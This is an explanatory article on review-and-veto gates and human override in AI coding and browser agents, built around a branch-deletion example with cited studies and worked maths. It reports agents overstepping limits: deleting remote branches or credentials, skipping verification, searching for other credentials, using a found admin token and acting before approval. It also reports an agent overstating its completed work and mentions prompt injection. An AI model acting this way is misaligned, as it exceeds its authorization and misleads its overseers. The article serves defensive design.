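# Review and Veto in Multi-Agent AI Systems, with Human Override

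## What the planner, the reviewer and the human each do

Some AI systems split work between one agent that proposes actions and another that can stop them, and give a person authority over both. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, using tools to reach a goal. Most current agents run on large language models, which by themselves only produce text. They act through tool calls, in which the model writes a request, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit or a network request, and the surrounding software carries it out. The system can check each request before the software carries it out.

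The planner is the agent that proposes actions and, in most systems, carries out the ones that are approved. The reviewer is a separate agent, model or rule check that judges a proposal before it takes effect. The gate is the point in the software where the proposal waits for that judgment. The human sets the task, answers questions along the way and can overrule both the planner and the reviewer. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each offer a mode that works like this.

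### The branch-deletion example

A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches." In the version-control program git, a branch is a separate line of work on the code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, selected a batch by pattern matching and issued a command to delete them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this case, taken from Anthropic's internal incident log, and gives three reasons to refuse such a command: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

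With a reviewer at the gate, the same request runs like this:

1. The user gives the planner the task.
2. The planner proposes a tool call that would delete a batch of branches on the shared server.
3. The software holds the call at the gate. The reviewer compares it with the user's words and refuses.
4. The software returns the refusal to the planner, with the reason.
5. The planner proposes something narrower, for instance deleting only local branches whose changes the main code already contains, or it stops and asks the user which branches to remove.

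The refusal in step 3 is a veto because it blocks the deletion. Asking the user in step 5 is an escalation, which passes the decision from the software to a person. If the user says to delete the remote branches too, the planner has an authorization it lacked, and the reviewer may judge the same command differently. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, *Auto-review*, describes the same choice after a refusal, between taking a materially safer route and asking the user, and forbids the planner to reach the same result by a workaround.

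The human can override the reviewer by stopping a deletion it allowed or allowing one it refused. The human can also take the reviewer's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's manual mode the user approves most file edits, shell commands and network requests, while in auto mode a second model reviews them.

Much of the clean-up may never reach the reviewer, because many systems let the planner work freely in a sandbox, a restricted environment where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. Coverage is the share of consequential actions that reach the reviewer. It falls if the planner can delete remote branches by a route that bypasses the reviewer, however good the reviewer's judgment is.

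The reviewer can also be wrong. Allowing the remote deletion would be a miss, and refusing to delete a branch that the user had named would be a false block. The miss rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless proposals that it refuses. The two rates are easy to misread side by side because they have different denominators. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, and the reviewer allows 3 of the 20 and refuses 10 of the other 980. Its miss rate is 3/20, or 15%, and its false-block rate is 10/980, or about 1%, even though 10 of its 27 refusals were mistakes.

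### Why the planner does not judge its own proposals

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for separating the reviewer from the planner in Codex. First, developers optimize the planner to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action should run. Second, developers can evaluate, monitor and improve the approval policy more easily when it sits in a separate model call. A separate reviewer does take more compute than having the planner check its own work.

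Anthropic's incident log has examples of this pressure. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. In another, the agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Neither case involved hostile intent, and both look like ordinary problem-solving that went beyond what the user had authorized.

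Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents overstep on harmless requests when there is no gate to stop them. They built 500 scenarios and tested four agent products on them in about 7,500 runs. One scenario resembles the branch example: a casual request to tidy a directory of five files, one of which holds the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. On paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the passage and in 17.1% without it.

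The agent could therefore respect a written boundary but failed to infer an unwritten one, and users rarely write their boundaries down. A reviewer has to make the same inference from the same vague sentence, but it has the advantage of having no task to finish. The product that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the three more permissive products. The products differ in other ways too, so this comparison only suggests that stopping to ask helps. But the underlying model can't explain all of the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the product.

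Self-checking has a second weakness, which would remain even if the planner had no stake in finishing. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions for risk or correctness, presented either as the model's own earlier output in the conversation or as material from the user in a fresh one. Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Models also became worse at telling good work from bad. The chance that a model scored a working patch above a failing one fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Extra reasoning did not consistently help, and stating in the prompt who had written the patch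 made little difference. Moving the judgment into a new conversation largely avoided the problem.

On this evidence the second party need not be a different model, since a fresh context removes most of the bias. It does not supply knowledge that the model lacks, though. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message, and defined the blind spot as

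blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's own) / (share corrected when it is the user's).

A model that fixes 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. But when Tsui showed models mistakes they had made naturally and not corrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which a fresh copy of the same model would also lack. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, therefore use models from different companies for the agents that write code and the agents that criticize it, expecting each to catch errors that models with the same training would miss.

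### Separation of duties

Accountants and security engineers divided work this way well before AI agents existed. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, states the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organization can fix the roles in advance so that nobody holds both, as with a planner and a permanent reviewer, or enforce the split at the moment of use. Under the two-person rule, which takes the second approach, any authorized person may start an operation and any *other* authorized person may complete it. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) drew on similar commercial practice for a computer security policy meant mainly to keep data correct rather than secret.

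*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protecting stored information, three of which closely describe the gate.

*Separation of privilege* means that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different parties hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. In the branch example, the planner issues the delete command but the reviewer has to permit it, so the branch isn't deleted just because the planner misread an instruction.

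*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since then. Similarly, a user's approval to delete one branch does not cover a later request to delete a batch of them.

Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system grants access only when a rule explicitly permits it, not whenever no rule forbids it. This makes mistakes easier to discover, because someone soon complains when a faulty permission rule refuses too much, but nobody may notice when a faulty prohibition lets something through. The same reasoning favours a fail-closed gate, which blocks the action if the reviewer breaks or times out, over a fail-open one, which lets it run. Anthropic also applies the principle to language, with a reviewer that treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized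 until the user says otherwise.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Current systems deliberately depart from one of them, complete mediation, when they exempt routine actions from review.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a reviewer actually divides power between participants. It takes a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and finds the smallest groups of participants that can bring about each one. In a bank, for example, a case handler with payment access can compensate a client alone. If the handler can only request payments and a payment reviewer can only approve them, compensation takes both. In Codex, the planner alone can bring about 53% of the achievable outcomes when review is on, and all of them when it is off.

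By this measure, a second agent that can delete the branches alone adds no check, though adding agents is often confused with adding checks. Powers are separated only when some outcome requires both parties. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, builds in some separations of this kind. For example, an agent can issue permissions to the agents it creates, but never to itself.

### What makes a refusal a veto

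Advice leaves the decision with the planner. Claude Code uses both vetoes and advice when its main agent delegates work to a subagent. A check before the subagent starts can deny the delegation, while a check when the subagent returns its results only attaches a warning, which the main agent then weighs. In the branch example, a warning would leave the decision about the deletion to the agent that had already judged it a good idea.

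Giving a reviewer more power does not necessarily improve decisions, because the reviewer can then overrule right decisions as well as wrong ones. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) reports tests of two models in two synthetic domains. How often overruling corrected a wrong decision or replaced a right one with a wrong one varied so much that no single rule about who prevails was best in every case.

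Majority voting differs from a veto once there are several reviewers. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues reject voting for their critics: any one of them can halt the work, so that a specialist who sees a fault is not outvoted by colleagues who do not. The price is more false blocks. Take three reviewers who err independently, each with a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 5%:

| Rule | Harmful proposals let through | Harmless proposals refused |
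|---|---|---|
| Any one can veto | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3% |
| Two of three must refuse | 3(0.2²)(0.8) + 0.2³ = 10.4% | 3(0.05²)(0.95) + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% |

Real reviewers, particularly copies of one model, tend to err together, which shrinks the gain from either rule.

A monitor reads the logs only after an action has run. It may spot a deletion of remote branches within a minute, but by then the server has dropped them. Review after the fact suits actions that leave a record to inspect and restore from. Claude Code lets the planner edit files inside the project without a reviewer because version control records those edits.

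A working veto creates its own design problems. One is deadlock, in which no proposal can go forward, as when the planner keeps rewording the same deletion and the reviewer keeps refusing it. Designers guard against this with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the planner after a set number of refusals. Another is capture, in which the reviewer's judgments come to serve the planner instead of the person the reviewer works for. Because of this risk, Anthropic hid the planner's own prose from its reviewer. A reviewer may also be unable to see the harm. The one in Codex evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it never sees what the planner does inside the sandbox.

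## Where the gate sits and what has to pass through it

A reviewer can veto only what reaches the gate, and in current coding agents most of what the planner does never gets there. Calling a second model takes time and money, so the software first sorts out the proposals that don't need it. The loop runs roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The software compares the action with fixed rules. A deny rule refuses it, an ask rule sends it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run.
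3. If no rule applies, the software checks whether the action belongs to an exempt class, such as reading a file. Exempt actions run.
4. The software holds every other action and calls the reviewer.
5. If the reviewer allows the action, the software executes it. If the reviewer refuses, the software returns the reason to the planner, which proposes something else or asks the user.
6. If the reviewer gives no verdict, a fail-closed gate refuses the action.

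The order of the rules matters when two of them match the same action. Anthropic gives developers who build their own agents a version with six checks, which run in this order: hooks (scripts the developer attaches), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a function in the developer's own program. Deny rules come before allow rules, so an action that matches both is blocked. Claude Code also applies deny rules before it calls the reviewer, and Anthropic recommends them for actions that must never run, whatever the user seems to want.

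### Plans, actions and finished output

The proposal at the gate can be a whole plan, one action or a finished piece of work.

| What waits at the gate | In the branch example | What review can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | "Delete every branch older than six months, local and remote" | A wrong goal or method, before any work is done | Steps that depart from the plan, and facts that emerge only along the way |
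| An action | The exact delete command | The damage that one command would do | Harm spread over steps that each look harmless |
| Finished output | The repository after the clean-up | Faults in how the parts fit together | Irreversible things the planner did on the way |

Claude Code offers a gate on plans. In plan mode, the planner can read files and explore, but in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves its plan. Approving the plan does not approve the actions that follow, so the user also chooses whether to have the reviewer check them or to approve each edit by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Users may also reject a plan because they want to change one of the many choices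 it contains, so the difference in rejection rates does not measure how much harm either gate prevents.

A gate that reviews actions needs a rule for what counts as one action. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat chained commands as a single action and, when the planner writes a script and then runs it, to judge what the script would do. In a newer option called Code Mode, the planner writes a program that makes many tool calls, and the reviewer judges the program once, before it runs. This makes action review more like plan review, because the reviewer decides before anyone knows what the calls will return.

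Software teams already had a gate on output in the pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number of approvals a change needs. By default, Copilot only gives its assessment. Output review can also be more thorough, because the reviewer can run the finished code. OpenAI found that a reviewer that could access the whole repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

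Some failures show up only in the output. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents programming tasks and checked the results with tests the agents could not see. When the project contained a page of coding rules, Codex's command-line version reported 11 of 36 steps complete, with its own tests passing, although more than half of the hidden tests failed. It had applied one of the rules to parts of the program where the task did not call for it. None of those edits was dangerous, so a gate on actions would probably have allowed them. An output reviewer that relied on the planner's own tests would also have approved the work.

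### Codex: review at the sandbox boundary

In Codex, the sandbox determines which actions need review. By default, the planner can read files, edit inside a designated folder and run local commands there without approval. It must request permission for anything the sandbox blocks, and Auto-review sends that request to a reviewer agent instead of the user.

OpenAI lists what triggers a review: shell commands that ask for wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the designated folders, calls to connected apps that need approval, and browser visits to a new site. Deleting branches on a shared server would trigger a review because the default sandbox has no network access. Auto-review changes who answers the request but does not change the sandbox boundary. Requests for permission to operate a desktop application still go straight to the user.

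Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the planner | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused | 7 |
| Refused, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, 3 did, or 240 times fewer, which is in line with OpenAI's overall figure of roughly 200. These ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox settings. Although 7.2% of actions were reviewed, this share does not measure the reviewer's coverage. The snapshot does not show how many of the 9,280 unreviewed actions were consequential, for example by overwriting work in the project folder.

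Users can move this boundary, sometimes further than they realize. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had a rule that let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. A Python program can do almost anything, so such a rule largely removes the gate. When too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adding narrow exceptions to the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

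### Claude Code: tiers of action and checks at handoffs

Claude Code's auto mode sorts proposals by the kind of action. The lowest tier holds tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and whatever the user's own rules allow. The next tier holds edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project. While it is on, auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as "any Python command", because they would create the same gap in review as in Codex.

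Anthropic has since added exceptions to the rules for what goes to the reviewer. Some files inside the project, such as git's own records and Claude Code's settings, can change how later commands behave, and edits to them go to the reviewer even when an allow rule matches. Commands that the software recognizes as deleting a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, bypass the reviewer by default. In a terminal, the software asks the user instead and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

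Delegation creates another problem for the gate. Suppose the user says "clean up old branches" and the main agent tells a subagent to delete every remote branch whose name starts with "feature." In the subagent's session, that instruction appears where the user's request normally would. A reviewer that looked only there would conclude that the user had authorized the deletion. Claude Code therefore reviews the instruction before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said.

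Once the subagent is running, each of its actions goes through the same rules and reviewer as the main agent's. The subagent cannot loosen these checks, because Claude Code ignores any permission mode in the subagent's configuration. The reviewer also checks messages between agents before delivery.

When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its work and final report, because a harmless assignment may have gone wrong midway, for instance if the subagent read a web page containing hostile instructions. The subagent's actions have already run by then, so a veto could only discard the report. If the reviewer finds a problem, the software instead delivers the report with a warning. If the reviewer is unavailable, the software delivers the report with a note that the main agent should verify the work. The return check therefore fails open, unlike the gate on individual actions, which fails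 closed.

### Chrome: a critic after planning and limits on where the agent can go

A browser agent can do little of its work in a sandbox, because useful clicks happen on live websites, often ones where the user is logged in. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a gate on each action instead. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, runs after the planner chooses its next action and vetoes the action if it does not serve the user's stated goal. If the user asked for a T-shirt and text on a page steers the planner toward messaging someone, the critic should veto the message. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page's unfiltered text. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and replans, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

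A second mechanism, Agent Origin Sets, limits where the agent can act. An origin is roughly one website, as the browser identifies it. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and sorts them into two sets, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients delivered, the recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site writable.

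Data from the readable sites can then pass only to the writable ones. This holds even if a hostile page misleads the planner and the critic fails to notice, which limits the damage. The planner cannot add a site on its own, because a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant before Chrome opens it. Web addresses can carry private data, so a fixed check also limits model-written addresses to known public ones. Chrome's first version tracked only the writable set.

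Chrome also requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking sites, or signs in with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause," because the software must first recognize that a step is consequential.

### Enforcing the gate outside the planner

In all three products, the software around the planner holds back the action. Many teams rely on something weaker, a page of rules in the project folder that the agent is supposed to read and follow. Dhuri set out to compare such a page with an enforced gate.

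Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the last running a DeepSeek model) worked on tasks that each offered a forbidden option. The option was a service route marked "do not use," a destructive administrative command, an instruction planted in the project's material, or an invented software package that a file recommended. Each agent worked on five projects of each kind under three conditions: no rules file, a rules file that addressed the forbidden option, and a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts to test the rules file by itself.

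Dhuri also built a gate for every kind of task except the package one. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock service that used no model, only a fixed list of forbidden requests to block and log. With the gate in place, agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests they sent. Without the gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file, and the service itself refused them in 3 of those 7.

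Dhuri meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script meant they ran only with it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a rules file makes agents less likely to take a forbidden option that is open to them, though it may. On the destructive tasks, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without the file, and with the file no found token reached the service. But in one run with the file, only the gate stopped seven forbidden requests from OpenCode. One of them used an administrator's token, although the file told OpenCode never to use a credential it had not been given for the task.

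All five runs with an attempt behind the gate came from OpenCode, so the rate is weak evidence about coding agents in general. The gate's record was perfect partly because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance. Where nobody can write such a list, the gate needs a reviewer that uses judgment, and that reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

Planners may also act before an approval arrives if nothing stops them. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built QuantHarness, in which AI agents turn a request for a trading strategy into tested code. In one test, the planner could start building a dataset while approval of its data sources was pending, or accept a short delay and wait. It tried to start early in 22 of 30 cases. The surrounding software blocked all 22 requests. When the researchers removed the check, the same 22 requests created files.

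*Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026), a user handbook, makes the same distinction between instructions, which advise an agent, and permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which constrain it. On this view, a company that writes its standards into a project file has recorded an intention, and those standards become a control only when the company puts them into settings that users cannot change.

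A written rule has more force if the reviewer also reads it. Claude Code's reviewer reads the project's instruction file and treats a remark like "don't push" in the conversation as grounds to block a push. But it has to find the remark again at every check, and the remark can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

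The gate's own settings need protection too. Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in the project folder, because a project downloaded from elsewhere could otherwise include its own exemptions.

### Tying an approval to one action and its current state

An approval covers one action in one situation. If either changes before execution, the software may run something the reviewer never judged. Let *a* be the action the reviewer saw and *s* the relevant state of the system at that moment, and let *a′* and *s′* be the action and state at execution. The gate should execute only if

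*a′ = a* and *s′ = s*,

and otherwise ask for a new review. To test the first condition, software can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. In practice any change to the contents changes the hash.

Mao and colleagues tested what happens without that comparison. In QuantHarness, a reviewer called the Judge recommends whether to accept a finished strategy, and the software then freezes the accepted version as final. In 14 of 30 tasks, the researchers replaced the strategy after the Judge had approved it. With the hash check on, the software blocked all 14 replacements and froze the 16 untouched strategies. With the check off, it froze all 30, including the 14 replacements. Because the researchers made the swaps themselves, the test shows that the check works when a swap occurs, but not how often planners would swap approved work.

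Deployed systems also limit an approval to what was reviewed. If someone adds commits (saved changes) to a pull request after Copilot has approved it, GitHub dismisses the approval. Claude Code can refuse an action if a hook altered its input after the review. When a user overrides a refusal in Codex, the approval covers a single retry of that exact action.

Checking the state is harder than checking the action. The command to delete a branch is the same before and after a colleague adds a week's work to it. Claude Code addresses one version of this problem by checking for unsaved changes before any command that could discard them and showing the result to the reviewer. It also blocks certain bulk deletions whose target is a variable the reviewer cannot resolve, until the planner writes out the actual path or the user names it. These measures show the reviewer the state accurately at the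 time of review, but it could still change before the command runs.

### From opt-in to default

Claude Code's reviewer went from a research preview to a default in under five months. Anthropic released it for Team plans on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on Team plans and the individual paid plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

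By late November, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider. Sessions at organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode, as do unattended runs launched from a script. In those unattended runs, the software refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's own code permits it.

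The other products leave more of the choice to customers. Codex uses Auto-review when the approval settings select it, although by April 2026 it accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage inside OpenAI. Copilot gained the ability to approve pull requests in September, but this is off until an administrator enables it. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

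## Whether the reviewer may only refuse, or also change the plan

A reviewer's authority over a pending proposal may range from commenting on it to writing a new one. The same opinion of a proposal leads to different outcomes depending on how much of the opinion is binding.

| Power | What the reviewer can do in the branch example | Who writes the command that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Warn that the batch includes remote branches | The planner, which may ignore the warning |
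| Refuse on any ground | Block the deletion for whatever reason it finds convincing | The planner, in a new proposal |
| Refuse only on stated grounds | Block the deletion if it can show that the command breaks a listed rule | The planner, in a new proposal |
| Amend | Strike the remote branches from the list and let the rest go | Both |
| Replace | Discard the command and archive the branches instead | The reviewer |

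In Codex, Claude Code and Chrome, the reviewer model can only allow or refuse an action, and the planner writes whatever comes next. Developers who build their own agents can give the reviewer more power. A hook in Anthropic's agent kit can allow an operation, block it, change its input or add information to the conversation. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, lists four responses a person can give to a waiting tool call: approve it, edit it, reject it with a reason, or answer in the tool's place. The last is meant for tools that ask the user a question, and LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action because the planner receives the answer as a successful result.

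Developers set the reviewer's powers separately for each tool. In LangChain's example, a person may edit a file before the planner writes it, but may only approve or reject a database command. When editing, the person can change the file's name or contents but can't switch to a different tool.

When a reviewer edits a tool call, the planner's conversation history still contains the original call, even though the software ran the edited one. LangChain therefore adds a notice that a human replaced the call and that the planner should not issue the original again. LangChain also recommends small edits, because a large one may lead the planner to rethink its approach and run the tool several times.

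A reviewer that rewrites a command becomes the author of part of it. Unless someone else reviews the new version, that part runs with only the reviewer's approval, which weakens the separation of privilege the reviewer was meant to provide.

### What replacement costs when the reviewer is wrong

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Fuad Ali measured what happens when a reviewer can replace a decision. The planner picks one of seven options under two duties in strict order. It must first satisfy a protected constraint, and then choose the option with the best total result among those that satisfy it. Every proposal is therefore in one of three states:

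- **Correct (C):** it satisfies the constraint and is the best option that does.
- **Violating (V):** it breaks the constraint.
- **Compliant but suboptimal (U):** it satisfies the constraint, but a better option does too.

The reviewer sees the task and the proposal, and fills in a record with the relevant values, whether the proposal breaks the constraint, and a recommended option, which may be the original one. Ali applied two rules to the same record. Under *broad override*, the recommendation becomes final whenever the software can read the record. Under the *evidence gate*, it becomes final only if the record correctly shows that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the recommended option satisfies it. Software checks the recorded values against the task data. The reviewer's judgment is the same under both rules, so any difference in outcome comes from how much authority each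 rule gives it.

For each state *s*, let δ*ₛ* be the chance of ending with the best option under the evidence gate minus the chance under broad override. If π*ₛ* is the share of proposals in that state, the overall effect of the gate is

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U.

Under the rules, the gate never intervenes on a correct proposal, so δ_C cannot be negative, and it never improves a compliant one, so δ_U cannot be positive. Measuring the sizes of these effects requires an experiment.

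Ali ran two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on two sets of 96 synthetic tasks. In the spatial set, each option is a policy at some distance from seven imaginary constituents, one of whom the constraint protects. The reviewer has to minimize the total weighted distance. In the portfolio set, each option is a bundle of public projects with a cost, a coverage figure for a protected group and a total benefit. Each model reviewed every task three times, once with a proposal in each state. The middle columns give the effect of the gate in percentage points:

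| Tasks and model | Correct | Violating | Suboptimal | Share of correct proposals above which the gate wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 2.3% |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 | 6.6% |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 | 46.2% |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 | 68.3% |

On the spatial tasks, each model used broad override to replace 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. In an easier version, where only one option satisfied the constraint, Qwen did this to 8 of 96 correct proposals and Mistral to 5. This suggests that both reviewers could apply a constraint but were poor at finding the best of several options that satisfied it. They were much better at this on the portfolio tasks, so the gate discarded a great many improvements there.

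The last column gives the share of proposals that must be correct for the gate to do better, leaving violations aside. Setting Δ to zero gives −δ_U / (δ_C − δ_U), which for Mistral on portfolios is 87.5 / 128.1, or 68.3%. If 80% of Mistral's portfolio proposals are correct, 5% violating and 15% suboptimal, the gate gains 0.80 × 40.6 − 0.15 × 87.5 ≈ 19 points. If only 40% are correct and 55% are suboptimal, it loses about 32 points. A team therefore needs to know how good its planner is before it can choose between the rules.

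When the three states were equally common, the gate raised the share of decisions that satisfied the constraint by 1.0 to 28.5 points across all four rows. If violating the constraint is far worse than missing an improvement, the gate may be the right choice even where Δ is negative.

Ali also had the models write their own proposals for the spatial tasks. Qwen produced 8 correct, 14 violating and 74 suboptimal proposals. Broad override corrected 2 of its choices and spoiled 7, leaving fewer best choices than with no review. The gate corrected 1 and spoiled none. Mistral produced only 4 correct proposals that review could spoil. Broad override corrected 6 of its choices and spoiled 4, while the gate changed none.

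One objection is that the form pushed reviewers into recommending something. Ali therefore repeated the spatial test on 48 tasks per state, with an explicit choice to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. These are the outcomes when a "replace" took effect without the evidence check:

| Proposal and outcome | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, spoiled | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Violating, made compliant | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
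| Suboptimal, best option reached | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Suboptimal, turned into a violation | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

Given the same menu of options, Qwen became so cautious that it left 19 violations in place, while Mistral replaced every correct proposal it reviewed. Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews, which is discouraging for designs that rely on a reviewer to escalate cases it cannot settle. Adding the evidence gate saved all 48 of Mistral's correct proposals and prevented the 5 new violations, but it also eliminated Mistral's 30 improvements.

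These are small models, and current reviewers may judge far better. The tasks also offer seven options in a table with a computable right answer, whereas a coding agent's next command is open-ended and people may disagree about it. The proposer and reviewer came from the same model family, so their errors may have been correlated. Both of Ali's rules let a valid recommendation take effect, so neither tested a reviewer that could only refuse. The size of the numbers probably won't carry over to a deployed system, but the accounting should, including its awkward implication that an evidence gate will enforce a constraint even if that constraint is incomplete.

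### Refusals and warnings can also spoil good work

A reviewer can do damage without writing the replacement plan. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict, partway through a task, whether an agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure passed a threshold, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, which resembles a veto, or let the action stand and added a warning, which is advice.

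Their formula has the same structure as Ali's. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = *p r* − (1 − *p*) *d*,

and intervention helps only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Despite this accuracy, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 on a set of multi-step questions fell from 64% to about 38% when its steps were undone and to 35–37% when it was given warnings. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points on the same questions. The difference came mainly from how well each agent handled interruptions.

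Intervention did help on simulated household tasks that agents nearly always failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, with *r* about 12% and *d* about 56%. Its failure rate was above the break-even rate of 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so the formula predicted a gain of roughly 4.5 points. In the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised success by 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before turning on a critic.

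Their measure is task success, so a reviewer gets no credit for preventing harm. A gate that protects a production database may be worth a few failed tasks. The agent also learned from their warnings only that failure was likely, while the reviewers in Codex and Claude Code return a reason, which should make a refusal easier to recover from.

### What a bare veto concedes to the planner

Ali's results favour letting the reviewer only refuse when it is a poor judge of what would be better. A model from political economy shows the danger of that limit when the reviewer judges well but the planner has different goals.

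*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local referendums on public spending. An official proposes a budget, and voters can accept or reject it but not change it. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. An official who wants to spend as much as possible will propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

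The same reasoning applies when a planner proposes how many of ten old branches to delete. The reviewer wants to delete 3, and the planner wants to delete all 10. The reviewer dislikes each branch too many as much as each branch too few, so it considers deleting 6 as bad as deleting none. It therefore accepts any plan to delete up to 6 branches and refuses any plan to delete more. A planner that knows this proposes 6, which leaves the reviewer no better off than if no branches were deleted.

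If the fallback is *q*, the reviewer's ideal is *v* and the planner's ideal is *c*, with *q* < *v* < *c*, the reviewer accepts any proposal from *q* to 2*v* − *q*. The planner gets the smaller of *c* and 2*v* − *q*.

| Who has what power | Calculation | Branches deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Planner acts alone | Its own ideal | 10 |
| Reviewer may only refuse | 2 × 3 − 0 | 6 |
| Reviewer may amend | The reviewer's ideal | 3 |
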